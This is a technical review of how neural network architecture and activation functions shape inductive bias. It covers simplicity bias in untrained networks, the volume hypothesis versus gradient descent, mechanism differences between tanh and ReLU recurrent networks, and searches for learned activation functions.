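The proofs of spectral bias are about networks being trained by gradient descent, so they can't show whether the bias comes from the network's design or from the training method. Experiments on untrained networks can separate the two. A network with random weights already computes some function, and if almost every random setting of the weights gives a simple function, gradient descent can't be the reason those functions are simple.

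### The method and its measures of complexity

An experimenter picks an architecture and an activation function, draws every weight at random, and records the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. A formula scores the complexity of these outputs. Repeating this with many fresh draws gives a distribution of scores for that design, which the experimenter can compare with the distributions for other designs.

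In 2024, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift*, did this for networks with two inputs and one output. They evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid, which gives 4,096 outputs that form a greyscale picture of the function. One of their scores is the average frequency of the waves that add up to this picture,

$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k |k|\,|\tilde f(k)|}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|},$$

where $|\tilde f(k)|$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. A function made of a wave of frequency 1 with strength 3 and a wave of frequency 9 with strength 1 scores $(3 \times 1 + 1 \times 9)/4 = 3$, the same as a single wave of frequency 3. The score can therefore hide a mixture of slow and fast changes, although in their random networks the strengths always had a single peak.

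Another measure of a function's simplicity is how well its outputs compress. The experimenter rounds the outputs to a few levels, writes them as a sequence, and runs the Lempel-Ziv (LZ) algorithm, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in the sequence. A regular sequence like 01010101 needs a smaller dictionary than an irregular one of the same length. The dictionary's size is a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

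Grids become impractical with many inputs, since ten inputs with 64 values each would need about $10^{18}$ evaluations. In 2025, Teney and colleagues instead measured total variation, which is how much the output moves up and down along straight paths between pairs of training inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2} \int_{x_1}^{x_2} |f'(x)|\,dx \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2} \sum_i |f(p_{i+1}) - f(p_i)|.$$

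Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs and the $p_i$ are points along the path. They used 200 paths with 100 points each. Before adding up the changes, they subtracted the straight line between the outputs at the two ends, so a linear model scores zero.

Suppose the outputs at five points along a path are 0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The straight line from the first output to the last is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and subtracting it leaves 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0. The four changes each have size 0.5, so the path's total variation score is 2. Total variation agreed closely with the Fourier score in their tests, but its values aren't comparable between datasets because the distances between training inputs differ.

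### The bias in random ReLU networks

The finding goes back to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions (about $3 \times 10^{38}$). If random weights produced all of these equally often, ten billion draws would almost certainly not repeat a function.

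In the experiment, some functions came up far more often than others, and all the common ones had low LZ complexity. The probability of the $r$-th most common function was fitted well by $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, which has no adjustable constants and gives about 1.1% for the most common function.

Valle Pérez and colleagues connect this to an upper bound from information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b},$$

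where $K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network. Complex functions can't be common under this bound, but the bound doesn't prove that any bias exists, so the sampling was necessary.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that random networks are biased towards functions with low LZ complexity, even among functions with the same proportion of yes and no answers, including those split evenly. Random networks also often give nearly the same answer to every input, and a list of 128 answers that are almost all "no" compresses well, but this alone would not explain the reported bias.

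In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved a version of the result for very wide ReLU networks that sort strings of $n$ bits into two classes. They measured simplicity by how many bits one must flip to change the class. For large $n$, the nearest string in the other class is on average at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi \ln n)}$ flips away, which is about 4.8 for $n = 1{,}000$. If the flips are random, the number needed grows in proportion to $n$, and in simulations it was about $n/3$. If a coin toss decided each string's class, one well-chosen flip or two random ones would typically be enough to change the class.

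A rough calculation explains the proportionality. In a wide ReLU network, flipping one bit changes the output by at most about $2/\sqrt{n}$ of its typical size. If successive changes are independent, $h$ flips change the output by about $2\sqrt{h/n}$ of its typical size. At $h = n/4$ the change is as large as the typical output, so the output's sign can change.

The same growth with $n$ holds for other activation functions, but the constant in front can be much smaller. With tanh and some settings of the random weights, this constant shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, so a deep tanh network of realistic size may change its answer after very few flips.

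### Activation functions, weight size and depth

*Neural Redshift* tested this dependence directly in MLPs with one to six layers, multiplying the usual range of starting weights by up to 10 for ReLU and similar functions, 20 for sine, 30 for Gaussian units (which output a bell-shaped bump) and 50 for tanh. SELU, which appears in the table, is another function similar to ReLU.

| Design | Complexity of random networks |
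|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| With residual connections | Low at every depth, for all activations |
| With layer normalisation | Almost independent of weight size, for all activations |
| With multiplicative gating | Rises with depth and weight size, even for ReLU |

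Widening the networks didn't change the typical complexity of the functions they computed with random weights, although extra units enlarge the set of functions a network can represent after training.

The effect of weight size follows from the activation functions' formulas. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten but leaves its shape unchanged. The same change makes a tanh unit steeper. $\tanh(x)$ rises from −0.76 to 0.76 between $x = -1$ and $1$, while $\tanh(10x)$ does so between $x = -0.1$ and $0.1$. A sine unit oscillates ten times as fast. Each further layer applies another steep or oscillating function to the result, so the complexity compounds with depth.

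A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving $x + g(Wx + b)$. Part of the signal bypasses every nonlinearity, which counteracts the compounding. Layer normalisation rescales the sums before they reach the activation function, so larger weights no longer make it steeper. Gating multiplies two functions of the input. The product of two waves with frequencies $a$ and $b$ contains a wave of frequency $a + b$, which is one way gating could raise complexity.

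Modern transformers combine parts that strengthen the preference for simple functions with parts that weaken it. SwiGLU, for example, is a gated layer, and the residual connections and normalisation around it have the opposite effect to gating. The table therefore can't be used to predict how swapping GELU for SwiGLU would change a full language model, and *Neural Redshift* didn't test that swap.

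The closest experiment used untrained copies of GPT-2. Each copy received one random token and generated 100 more by always taking the most probable next token. The LZ complexity of the text was averaged over 1,000 sequences for each design. The standard version, with GELU, produced fairly repetitive sequences. ReLU made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine made them more complex. Increasing the scale factor in the normalisation layers generally raised complexity, though some of the curves had unexplained bumps. A repetitive sequence is only indirect evidence of a simple function, because the model's own output becomes its next input.

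### What survives training

The random-network results matter for generalisation only if they predict something about trained networks. *Neural Redshift* tested this on a variant of modular addition. The inputs were integers from 0 to 15, and the label showed whether their sum modulo $M$ fell in the lower part of its range. A smaller $M$ makes the label alternate more often as the sum grows.

ReLU networks generalised at $M = 10$ but not at 7 or 4, even though they could fit the training data perfectly. With a tuned prefactor $\alpha$ in $g(\alpha(Wx + b))$, some tanh, Gaussian and sine networks solved all three versions. The prefactor changes the steepness of the activation without changing the starting weights. For Gaussian units, the best prefactor was larger for more complex targets.

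In a second task, the choice of prefactor changed how much networks relied on a shortcut. The task paired handwritten digits from MNIST with a band of colour. Both the digit's value and the colour predicted the training target, except that the colour was random in 3% of examples. Networks with a small prefactor relied on the colour, the simpler signal. Networks with an intermediate prefactor read the digit most accurately, and accuracy on the digit fell again at larger prefactors.

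Matching an architecture's typical complexity to the target's helped it generalise, but some activation functions failed on modular addition at every prefactor. The paper's general rule, that the architecture whose typical complexity is closer to the target's will generalise better, is therefore too strong. Two functions can have the same complexity score and quite different shapes.

At the opposite extreme, a network built from sine units with fixed frequencies and adjustable strengths had no preference among frequencies. Trained on 40% of the pixels of a photograph, it reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked essentially random, which illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem.

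The experimenters also tested where a trained network stores its complexity. After training networks on the photograph, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks went back to simple functions, while tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of the complexity they gained in training. This suggests that a complex function in a ReLU network depends on a precise arrangement of weights, which training can find but random draws almost never produce.

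The function a network starts with seems to matter less than the network's design. In preliminary experiments, networks trained first on rapidly varying waves and then on slower ones kept fast components for a while, and tanh networks kept them longer than ReLU networks did. These components disappeared with enough further training.

### Architecture or gradient descent?

These experiments show that activation functions affect the outcome, but they don't settle how much of a network's ability to generalise comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the volume hypothesis as the idea that, apart from the loss, relative volumes in weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. On this view, training finds networks that generalise because most weight settings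 that fit the data generalise.

Suppose we draw random networks and keep only those that fit a training set $S$. If $P(f)$ is the probability of drawing the function $f$ and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit, then each function that fits has probability $P(f)/P(S)$ among the networks we keep. If one of these functions was a thousand times as likely as another before the selection, it still is afterwards. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent picks among fitting networks in roughly this way.

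Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a ReLU network a million times, from different random weights, to separate odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. Of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible labellings, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the trained networks and 90% of the probability under random draws. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random draws. The agreement extended to convolutional and LSTM networks and to other optimisers, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

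Drawing weights at random until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues calculated the random-draw probabilities with a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Critics of the volume hypothesis doubt that the calculation holds for networks of ordinary width.

A more direct test, called guess and check, samples finite networks at random until some fit the training data. It works only for tiny training sets, since a classifier that guesses at random fits 16 binary labels once in 65,536 tries on average. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used it in 2022 and concluded that the random networks that fit generalise much as trained ones do.

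Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that conclusion to the starting weights. They trained small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess and check gave 82.8% test accuracy, and gradient descent from the large starting weights of the 2022 experiment gave 83.6%. From standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training almost stops. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because it doesn't change a ReLU network's classifications.

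Even so, 82.8% is far above the 50% that a learner with no bias would get, so the architecture contributed a good deal. Peleg and Hein also found that extra width helped gradient descent but not random networks, while extra depth hurt both. They attribute the width effect to gradient descent and the depth effect to the architecture.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that guess and check can fail in a simplified setting where the network must reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. With linear, tanh or sine activations, guess and check gets worse as width grows, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. This theorem does not cover ReLU. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent can succeed in such problems. With linear activations, though, greater depth makes guess and check better, eventually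 to the point of perfect reconstruction.

The amount of training data explains part of the conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied ReLU networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, which let them go beyond the reach of guess and check. For their basic network on MNIST with all ten digits, the test accuracies were:

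| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank with more data in their other networks and on pictures of clothing, though not at every step. At 600 images, gradient descent still led by 5 to 14 points. The near-tie that Mingard and colleagues found at 10,000 images fits this trend, but the experiments differ too much to combine into one curve.

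Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that the architecture determines which functions are abundant in weight space, and that a simplicity bias isn't an inevitable result of gradient descent. They trained MLPs on real-world tabular data, took flat two-dimensional slices through weight space around the trained solutions, and measured complexity as total variation at each point of a grid on the slice. Complexity rose during training in every model. Weight settings near the most accurate model, which used activation functions learned for the task, gave much more complex functions than those near a ReLU model.

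The maps show that activation functions affect the networks near a solution in weight space. However, these nearby networks needn't fit the training data, so we can't infer from their abundance what a typical network that fits the data would look like. The best model's solution was also simpler than its surroundings, so training hadn't landed on a typical point in that region.

On balance, the architecture supplies a large part of the bias towards simple functions, and gradient descent adds to it, most visibly when data are scarce. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) investigates volume as an explanation for generalisation, but also accepts that gradient descent has further biases that favour it. The activation function can affect both sources of bias. It changes which functions random weights produce and, through the neural tangent kernel, which functions gradient descent learns first.

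### Simple by which measure?

Whether untrained networks favour simple functions depends on the definition of simplicity. The parity function, which determines whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can compute it. But flipping any single bit changes the answer, and De Palma and colleagues' theorem implies that random wide networks produce parity with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of the string. The claim that networks favour simple functions is therefore false if "simple" means having a short description. Safety arguments that use the simplicity of a goal or rule to predict what a model will learn have the same ambiguity.

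The input encoding also matters. Consider a network that must decide whether a whole number from 0 to 15 is even. If it receives the number as a single input, the answer alternates at every step, so the function has a high frequency. If it receives the four binary digits as separate inputs, the answer depends only on the last digit, and a single linear unit can compute it. A ReLU network's bias therefore favours learning the task from binary digits and works against learning it from a single number.

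## Swapping only the activation function: same task, same score, different mechanism

Measurements on random weights cannot show what mechanism a network learns in training. An experimenter can study this by training many copies of one network on the same task, changing only the activation function. If all the copies reach the same score, the change is the likely cause of any consistent difference in how they work or handle unfamiliar inputs.

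In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) ran this experiment on recurrent networks. Neuroscientists train such networks on laboratory tasks to get ideas about how a brain might solve them. They have used ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units fairly interchangeably, assuming the choice doesn't affect the mechanism.

### Six designs, three tasks

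Each network had 100 units, all connected to one another, and their activities $y$ followed the equation

$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + f(W_{\text{rec}}\,y + W_{\text{inp}}\,u),$$

where $u$ is the input, $f$ is the activation function and $\tau$ sets the pace. A unit's activity drifts towards whatever $f$ gives for its current summed input.

In the main task, the network receives a "motion" signal and a "colour" signal, each pointing left or right with some strength. It has to answer according to whichever signal a cue indicates and ignore the other. The cue is part of the input, so the training data determine which signal to follow, which they didn't in the red-square problem. They don't determine how the network should ignore the other signal, or whether its method has to work for signals stronger than any in training. The training set combined 15 values of each signal with two cues, giving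 450 kinds of trial.

The six designs were the three activation functions, each with and without Dale's law. This constraint, borrowed from biology, makes each unit's outgoing connections either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Tolmachev and Engel trained 100 networks of each design to similar performance and analysed the best 50. The other 50 gave similar results.

On every measure of internal activity, the tanh networks clustered well away from the ReLU and sigmoid networks. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, activity stayed near its starting point while only the cue was on, then spread out once the signals arrived. In tanh networks, activity for the two cues separated immediately. Some of these differences already existed in networks with random weights, so on their own they are weak evidence of what the networks had learned.

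The fixed points are better evidence. A fixed point is a state in which the network stays for as long as its input is constant. After training, the fixed points differed by activation function, but they were largely indistinguishable before training or when the experimenters shuffled the trained connections.

### Two ways to ignore a signal

To find the mechanism, Tolmachev and Engel used a method from *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025). It fits an eight-node circuit to the activity of the full network and also requires the circuit to perform the task. Two nodes represent the cues, four the signals (left and right motion, left and right colour) and two the choices. The circuits fitted to the ten best networks of each design accounted for 71% to 92% of the variation in activity and at least 95% of the variation in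 output.

In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue nodes inhibit the nodes that carry the irrelevant signal. In tanh networks, the cue nodes instead push those nodes so far up the curve that further input barely changes their output.

As a made-up example, suppose inhibition subtracts 2 from a ReLU node's input, while a tanh node receives an extra 3.

| Strength $s$ of the irrelevant signal | Inhibited node, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$ | Saturated node, $\tanh(3+s)$ |
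|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.000 |

If no training signal is stronger than 1, both nodes are practically constant throughout training and neither network uses the signal. The ReLU node's output stays at zero for only 1 unit beyond that range, and the node gets no gradient that would widen this margin, because ReLU's slope is zero wherever its output is zero.

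A node stuck near 1 still affects the output, so the tanh circuit has to cancel it. The cue does this by pushing the relevant node close to $-1$. With no signal, the irrelevant node gives $\tanh(3) = 0.995$ and the relevant node gives $\tanh(-3) = -0.995$, so their sum is zero. A signal of strength 3 at the relevant node raises that node to $\tanh(0) = 0$, and the sum rises to 0.995. The same signal at the irrelevant node raises the sum by less than 0.005.

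Sigmoid networks use inhibition even though the sigmoid, like tanh, levels off at both ends. This is probably because the experimenters kept all input and output weights non-negative in every design. Under that constraint, tanh nodes can still cancel each other at the output because their values can be negative, whereas ReLU and sigmoid nodes are never negative, so their contributions can only add up. Networks with unconstrained output weights would test this explanation, but the experiment had none. The explanation does fit the argument in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) that a few biological details, such as firing rates that can't go below zero, largely determine what single neurons respond to.

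### Signals stronger than any in training

The two circuits should behave differently outside the training range. A strong enough irrelevant signal should overcome the inhibition in a ReLU network, but in a tanh network it should only push a node further along the flat part of its curve.

Simulations confirmed both predictions. As the irrelevant signal grew beyond its training range, it increasingly affected the choices of the ReLU networks but still did not affect those of the tanh networks. Tolmachev and Engel say that sigmoid networks behaved like ReLU networks, but they don't show those data.

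This test is more convincing than the quality of the fit, because the circuits came from activity inside the training range and correctly predicted behaviour outside it. Langdon and Engel also tested the inhibition circuit by changing the connections of a full ReLU network in ways that corresponded to changes in the small circuit, and the network's behaviour changed as the circuit predicted. Their derivation of that correspondence relies on ReLU being made of straight pieces, so it doesn't carry over directly to tanh.

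Saturation was more robust here, but it isn't always safer. It protects in only one direction. The node in the table holds steady for any positive $s$, but its output drops to zero at $s = -3$. Bounded units also limit the response to signals that matter, and sometimes a very strong signal, such as an alarm, should interrupt whatever the network is doing.

People don't ignore strong distractions either. In the Stroop effect, they make more mistakes when part of a stimulus conflicts with the part they must report, such as when they must name the ink colour of the word "green" printed in red. Tolmachev and Engel therefore regard the ReLU and sigmoid networks as closer to human behaviour, even though the tanh solution is more robust. Langdon and Engel found signs of inhibition similar to the inhibition in ReLU networks when they fitted their circuit to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of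 monkeys doing a similar task.

### How clean is the comparison?

The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the activation function. All networks had the same size, data, loss, optimiser and learning rate, and with 50 networks per design the result can't come from a few lucky seeds. However, results for the sigmoid were reported at only one steepness, 7.5, and the tanh networks under Dale's law started with a different balance of excitation and inhibition from the others. The shared learning rate and activity penalty may also suit some activation functions better than others.

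A bigger problem is that the results may not generalise, since they come from networks of 100 units on simple tasks. Tolmachev and Engel repeated the activity and fixed-point comparisons on two more tasks. One was to indicate whether a number was above 0.5, and the other was to remember a number and output it later. Tanh networks again differed from the ReLU and sigmoid networks, but sigmoid networks were often about as different from ReLU networks as from tanh ones. They ran the circuit analysis and the out-of-range test only on the main task.

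The size of the swap matters too. Tolmachev and Engel find it hard to imagine a task on which ReLU and a sharp softplus would lead to different solutions. Softplus is the function

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x}),$$

which is nearly identical to ReLU when $\beta$ is large. As $\beta$ shrinks, it becomes more like a straight line over the range the network uses, and at some point the network can no longer solve nonlinear tasks. That loss could be gradual or sudden, so a small change to the formula doesn't guarantee a small change in the solution.

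For some tasks, one activation function allows a much smaller circuit. In the three-bit flip-flop task, the network has to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was +1 or −1. A single tanh unit that feeds its output back to itself can store one bit. With a feedback weight of 2, its steady states satisfy $y = \tanh(2y)$, which has stable solutions at about 0.96 and −0.96. With strong feedback, a single ReLU unit either falls to zero or grows without limit. It has no such pair of stable states, so ReLU networks need several units per bit.

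### Shared fixed points in a larger survey

An earlier and larger study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They combined four recurrent architectures, including the LSTM, with ReLU or tanh, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 seeds for each combination. They tuned the learning rate separately for each combination, so one of the doubts about Tolmachev and Engel's comparison does not apply here.

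They compared the networks in two ways. The geometric comparison measured how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. For the topological comparison, they drew a graph for each network, with the fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving from one to another as links. The graph leaves out where the fixed points lie.

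On the flip-flop task, the graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. The networks had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, and unstable ones that routed activity between them. On a task that required producing sine waves of a given frequency, the topology didn't vary systematically with either architecture or activation function. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the underlying computation is often universal even when the geometry differs between networks.

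The third task was the exception, because there the topology clustered by activation function, though not strongly by architecture. The network had to add up one of two noisy signals, chosen by a cue, and ignore the other. The usual solution is a line attractor, a row of fixed points. The network's state can rest anywhere along the row, and its position stores the running total. This task closely resembles the one in which Tolmachev and Engel found two circuits, so the studies agree where they overlap.

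Elsewhere, the disagreement is mostly about what counts as the same solution. Two networks can have identical graphs but fixed points in different places, and Tolmachev and Engel argue that this can mean different circuits and different behaviour on new inputs. The topological method also requires the networks to have the same number of fixed points. On the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the networks that didn't, which were fewer than 10%.

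In one comparison in their survey, a trained tanh network's activity was more similar to that of an untrained ReLU network than to that of a trained one. Measures of geometric similarity can therefore reflect the shape of the activation function more than what the network has learned.

### A bias towards one mechanism

An activation function can make one mechanism likely without ruling out others. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 tanh networks to add up a cued signal, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, and all 40 arrived at the line attractor.

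Qian and Pehlevan then trained another tanh network with an extra penalty, which was high when its activity could linearly predict the activity of a standard network. The new network also solved the task, but it kept the running total in oscillating activity instead of a line attractor. On some tasks, networks trained this way did better than standard ones under difficult or out-of-distribution conditions. Ordinary training therefore led to the line attractor even though tanh units could solve the task another way. The study used only tanh, so it can't show how much of that tendency comes from tanh in particular.

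Other studies of recurrent networks differ on whether the activation function matters. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) lists several in which the choice between ReLU and tanh made no notable difference, including work on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations. Tolmachev and Engel cite another study in which grid cells appeared in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks.

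*Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (2026) studies networks that replay earlier movements through space, much as the hippocampus does during rest. The study reran key experiments with tanh in place of ReLU-like functions and kept all other settings the same. Adding momentum to the activity still sped up replay, but adaptation, which makes recently active units less responsive, no longer slowed it noticeably. Swapping the activation function can preserve one finding and remove another, so a mechanism found with one function needs to be tested again with a different one.

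### Structure from labels or from inputs

The effect also appears in feedforward networks. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*. The inputs came from four randomly placed clusters, two labelled 0 and two labelled 1.

Both tanh and ReLU networks learned the labels, but their hidden layers organised the inputs differently. Tanh networks moved clusters with the same label together, while ReLU networks kept more of the original arrangement. To measure this, Alleman and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could use the hidden layer to recover groupings of the four clusters that the network had never trained on. Recovering these groupings became easier during training in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks, although it remained possible in both.

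The cause lies in the gradient. The weights $w$ of a hidden unit change by

$$\Delta w \propto \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(w \cdot x_i)\, x_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the error signal for input $x_i$ and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. An input affects the unit's weights only as far as the slope at that input allows.

Suppose two inputs have the same label and the same error, and a unit's summed input is 1.5 for the first and −0.2 for the second. ReLU has slope 1 at the first and 0 at the second, so the unit learns only from the input that already activates it and becomes more specialised. Tanh has slope 0.18 at 1.5 and 0.96 at −0.2, so the unit learns about five times as much from the input it barely responds to, and its responses to the two inputs become more similar. Across the hidden layer, this produces ReLU units that respond mainly to particular clusters and tanh units that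 mostly reflect the label.

Two features of tanh could be responsible, its levelling off at both ends or its symmetry around zero. To separate them, Alleman and colleagues built a ReLU that stops rising at 1,

$$f(x) = \min(\max(x, 0), 1).$$

Networks using an activation function that levels off at both ends but isn't symmetric around zero behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was straight around zero had only a modest effect. Levelling off at both ends was therefore the main cause of the tanh networks' behaviour.

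In this experiment, a function that is bounded and never negative behaved like tanh, but in Tolmachev and Engel's main task, the sigmoid, which has the same two properties, behaved like ReLU. So no single ranking of activation functions by similarity works in every case, because the property that matters depends on the task and on the other constraints on the network.

The contrast between tanh and ReLU also depends on the data. When Alleman and colleagues arranged the clusters so that no straight boundary could separate the labels, networks with a single hidden layer couldn't organise the clusters by label with either function. With enough noise in the training inputs, tanh networks switched rather abruptly to arrangements like those of ReLU networks. The difference persisted in networks with five or ten hidden layers, and in convolutional networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10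 and STL-10, though its size varied.

Neither arrangement is better for everything. If the hidden layer encodes a label the same way under all conditions, a classifier fitted under one condition tends to work under others. But a network that has discarded the differences between inputs with the same label may be a worse starting point for a new task that depends on them.

### The learning dynamics solved exactly

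*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, July 2026) derives equations that explain this contrast. Its setting has two shapes and two colours, like the red-square problem, but all four combinations appear in training.

Yang and colleagues track a quantity they call abstraction, $\alpha$, which compares how the hidden layer encodes shape for red and blue objects. It is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one from the average activity for red circles to the average for red squares, and the other from the average for blue circles to the average for blue squares. If $\alpha = 1$, the network encodes shape in the same direction for both colours. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activity, can then learn shape from red objects and apply it to blue ones. If $\alpha$ is negative, a probe trained on red objects will tend to get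 blue ones wrong.

For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, the value at the end of training is

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ is how strongly the inputs separate red squares and blue circles from the rest, divided by how strongly they separate squares from circles. $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the training targets. With $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, $\alpha$ is 1/3. If the targets are clean labels for shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 1 regardless of the inputs.

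Networks with the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, stay close to this formula when the curve is shallow and the penalty on output weights is weak. ReLU networks don't. With clean targets and some symmetry assumptions, their final $\alpha$ depends on the inputs through an angle $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi$:

$$\nu_x = \frac{2\pi - \theta - \sin\theta}{\theta - \sin\theta}, \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1 + 3\cos\theta}{3 + \cos\theta}.$$

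At $\theta = \pi$ this gives $\nu_x = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. For smaller $\nu_x$, $\alpha$ stays at 1, and for larger $\nu_x$ it falls. It reaches zero at $\nu_x \approx 3.5$ and $-1/3$ at $\nu_x \approx 6.5$, where a linear network with the same clean targets would still reach 1. This matches Alleman and colleagues' observation that S-shaped functions follow the labels while ReLU depends more on the inputs. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on inputs may help ReLU-like functions in next-word prediction, where nobody designs clean targets.

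Unlike the neural tangent kernel limit, this theory allows the hidden layer to change during training. It still assumes infinite width for the nonlinear networks, output weights that are always optimal for the current hidden layer, and data with a particular symmetry. Yang and colleagues identify deep nonlinear networks as the remaining hard case.

They also prove that, in this setting, neither the error function nor ReLU can increase a positive $\alpha$, and both usually lower it. To see whether something similar holds in large models, they replaced GELU with a straight line in a single feed-forward block of a trained model and measured $\alpha$ just after that block.

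In Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's open language models, this raised $\alpha$ for all 18 concepts tested. Each concept was a relation between two languages, such as the one linking "man" to "hombre". Linear probes did at least as well on 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point. In the image model DINOv3, $\alpha$ for shape rose or stayed level in every layer. These tests changed the function only after training, so they measure how GELU affects the activity passing through it, not what the models would have learned with a different function.

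## Searching for activation functions that generalise better

ReLU, tanh and GELU are only three of a huge number of possible activation functions. An automated search can look for a function that suits a given task, and comparing the result with ReLU shows how well ReLU's inductive bias fits that task. The searches that produced Swish and squared ReLU aimed for better performance on ordinary benchmarks. More recent searches score each candidate by how well networks that use it generalise, sometimes to data unlike the training data. Their results therefore depend heavily on the data used for scoring.

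### Learning the shape of the function

In 2025, Teney and colleagues made the activation function adjustable by using a spline, in this case a chain of straight segments joining about 50 points spaced evenly between −5 and 5. The height of each point can change, so the spline can approximate a ReLU, a sine wave or a jagged shape with no name. The function is flat beyond the end points.

The search has two nested loops. The inner loop starts a network from random weights and trains it on one part of the data with the spline held fixed. The outer loop measures the trained network's loss on another part of the data and adjusts the heights to lower it. With $\psi$ for the heights and $\theta$ for the weights, the search looks for

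$$\min_\psi \; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\psi), \psi\big), \qquad \theta^*(\psi) \approx \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \psi).$$

Each round uses new random weights and a new split of the data, so the search favours splines that work from many starting points. Most earlier methods trained the activation function and the weights together to fit the training data. The resulting function may suit a finished network but be a poor choice for starting training.

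Computing exact gradients for the outer loop would take too much memory, because it means backpropagating through the whole inner training run. Teney and colleagues backpropagated through only the last few steps, typically five. They also used narrow networks and gradually lengthened the inner runs. The search often got stuck, so they repeated it with different settings and kept the function that did best on validation data after a fresh training run. They then fixed the spline and could train new networks with it as they would with ReLU.

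One of their checks suggests that the held-out data contributed little on a task with clothing images. ReLU networks reached 53.1% accuracy, and networks with a learned spline activation reached 57.2%. When the outer loop lowered the training loss instead of the held-out loss, accuracy was still 56.7%, so most of the gain came from making the activation function's shape learnable. Held-out data matter more when they differ in kind from the training data, as in the shortcut experiment below.

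### Images, numbers and tables

The search found little to improve for image classification. Teney and colleagues trained MLPs on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The search produced a smooth curve very close to GELU when it started from ReLU, and wavelets (short bursts of oscillation) when it started from a flat line. The wavelets did about as well, so ReLU-like functions are a good choice for these datasets but not the only one. The experiment didn't test whether networks with these different functions make the same predictions on unfamiliar images.

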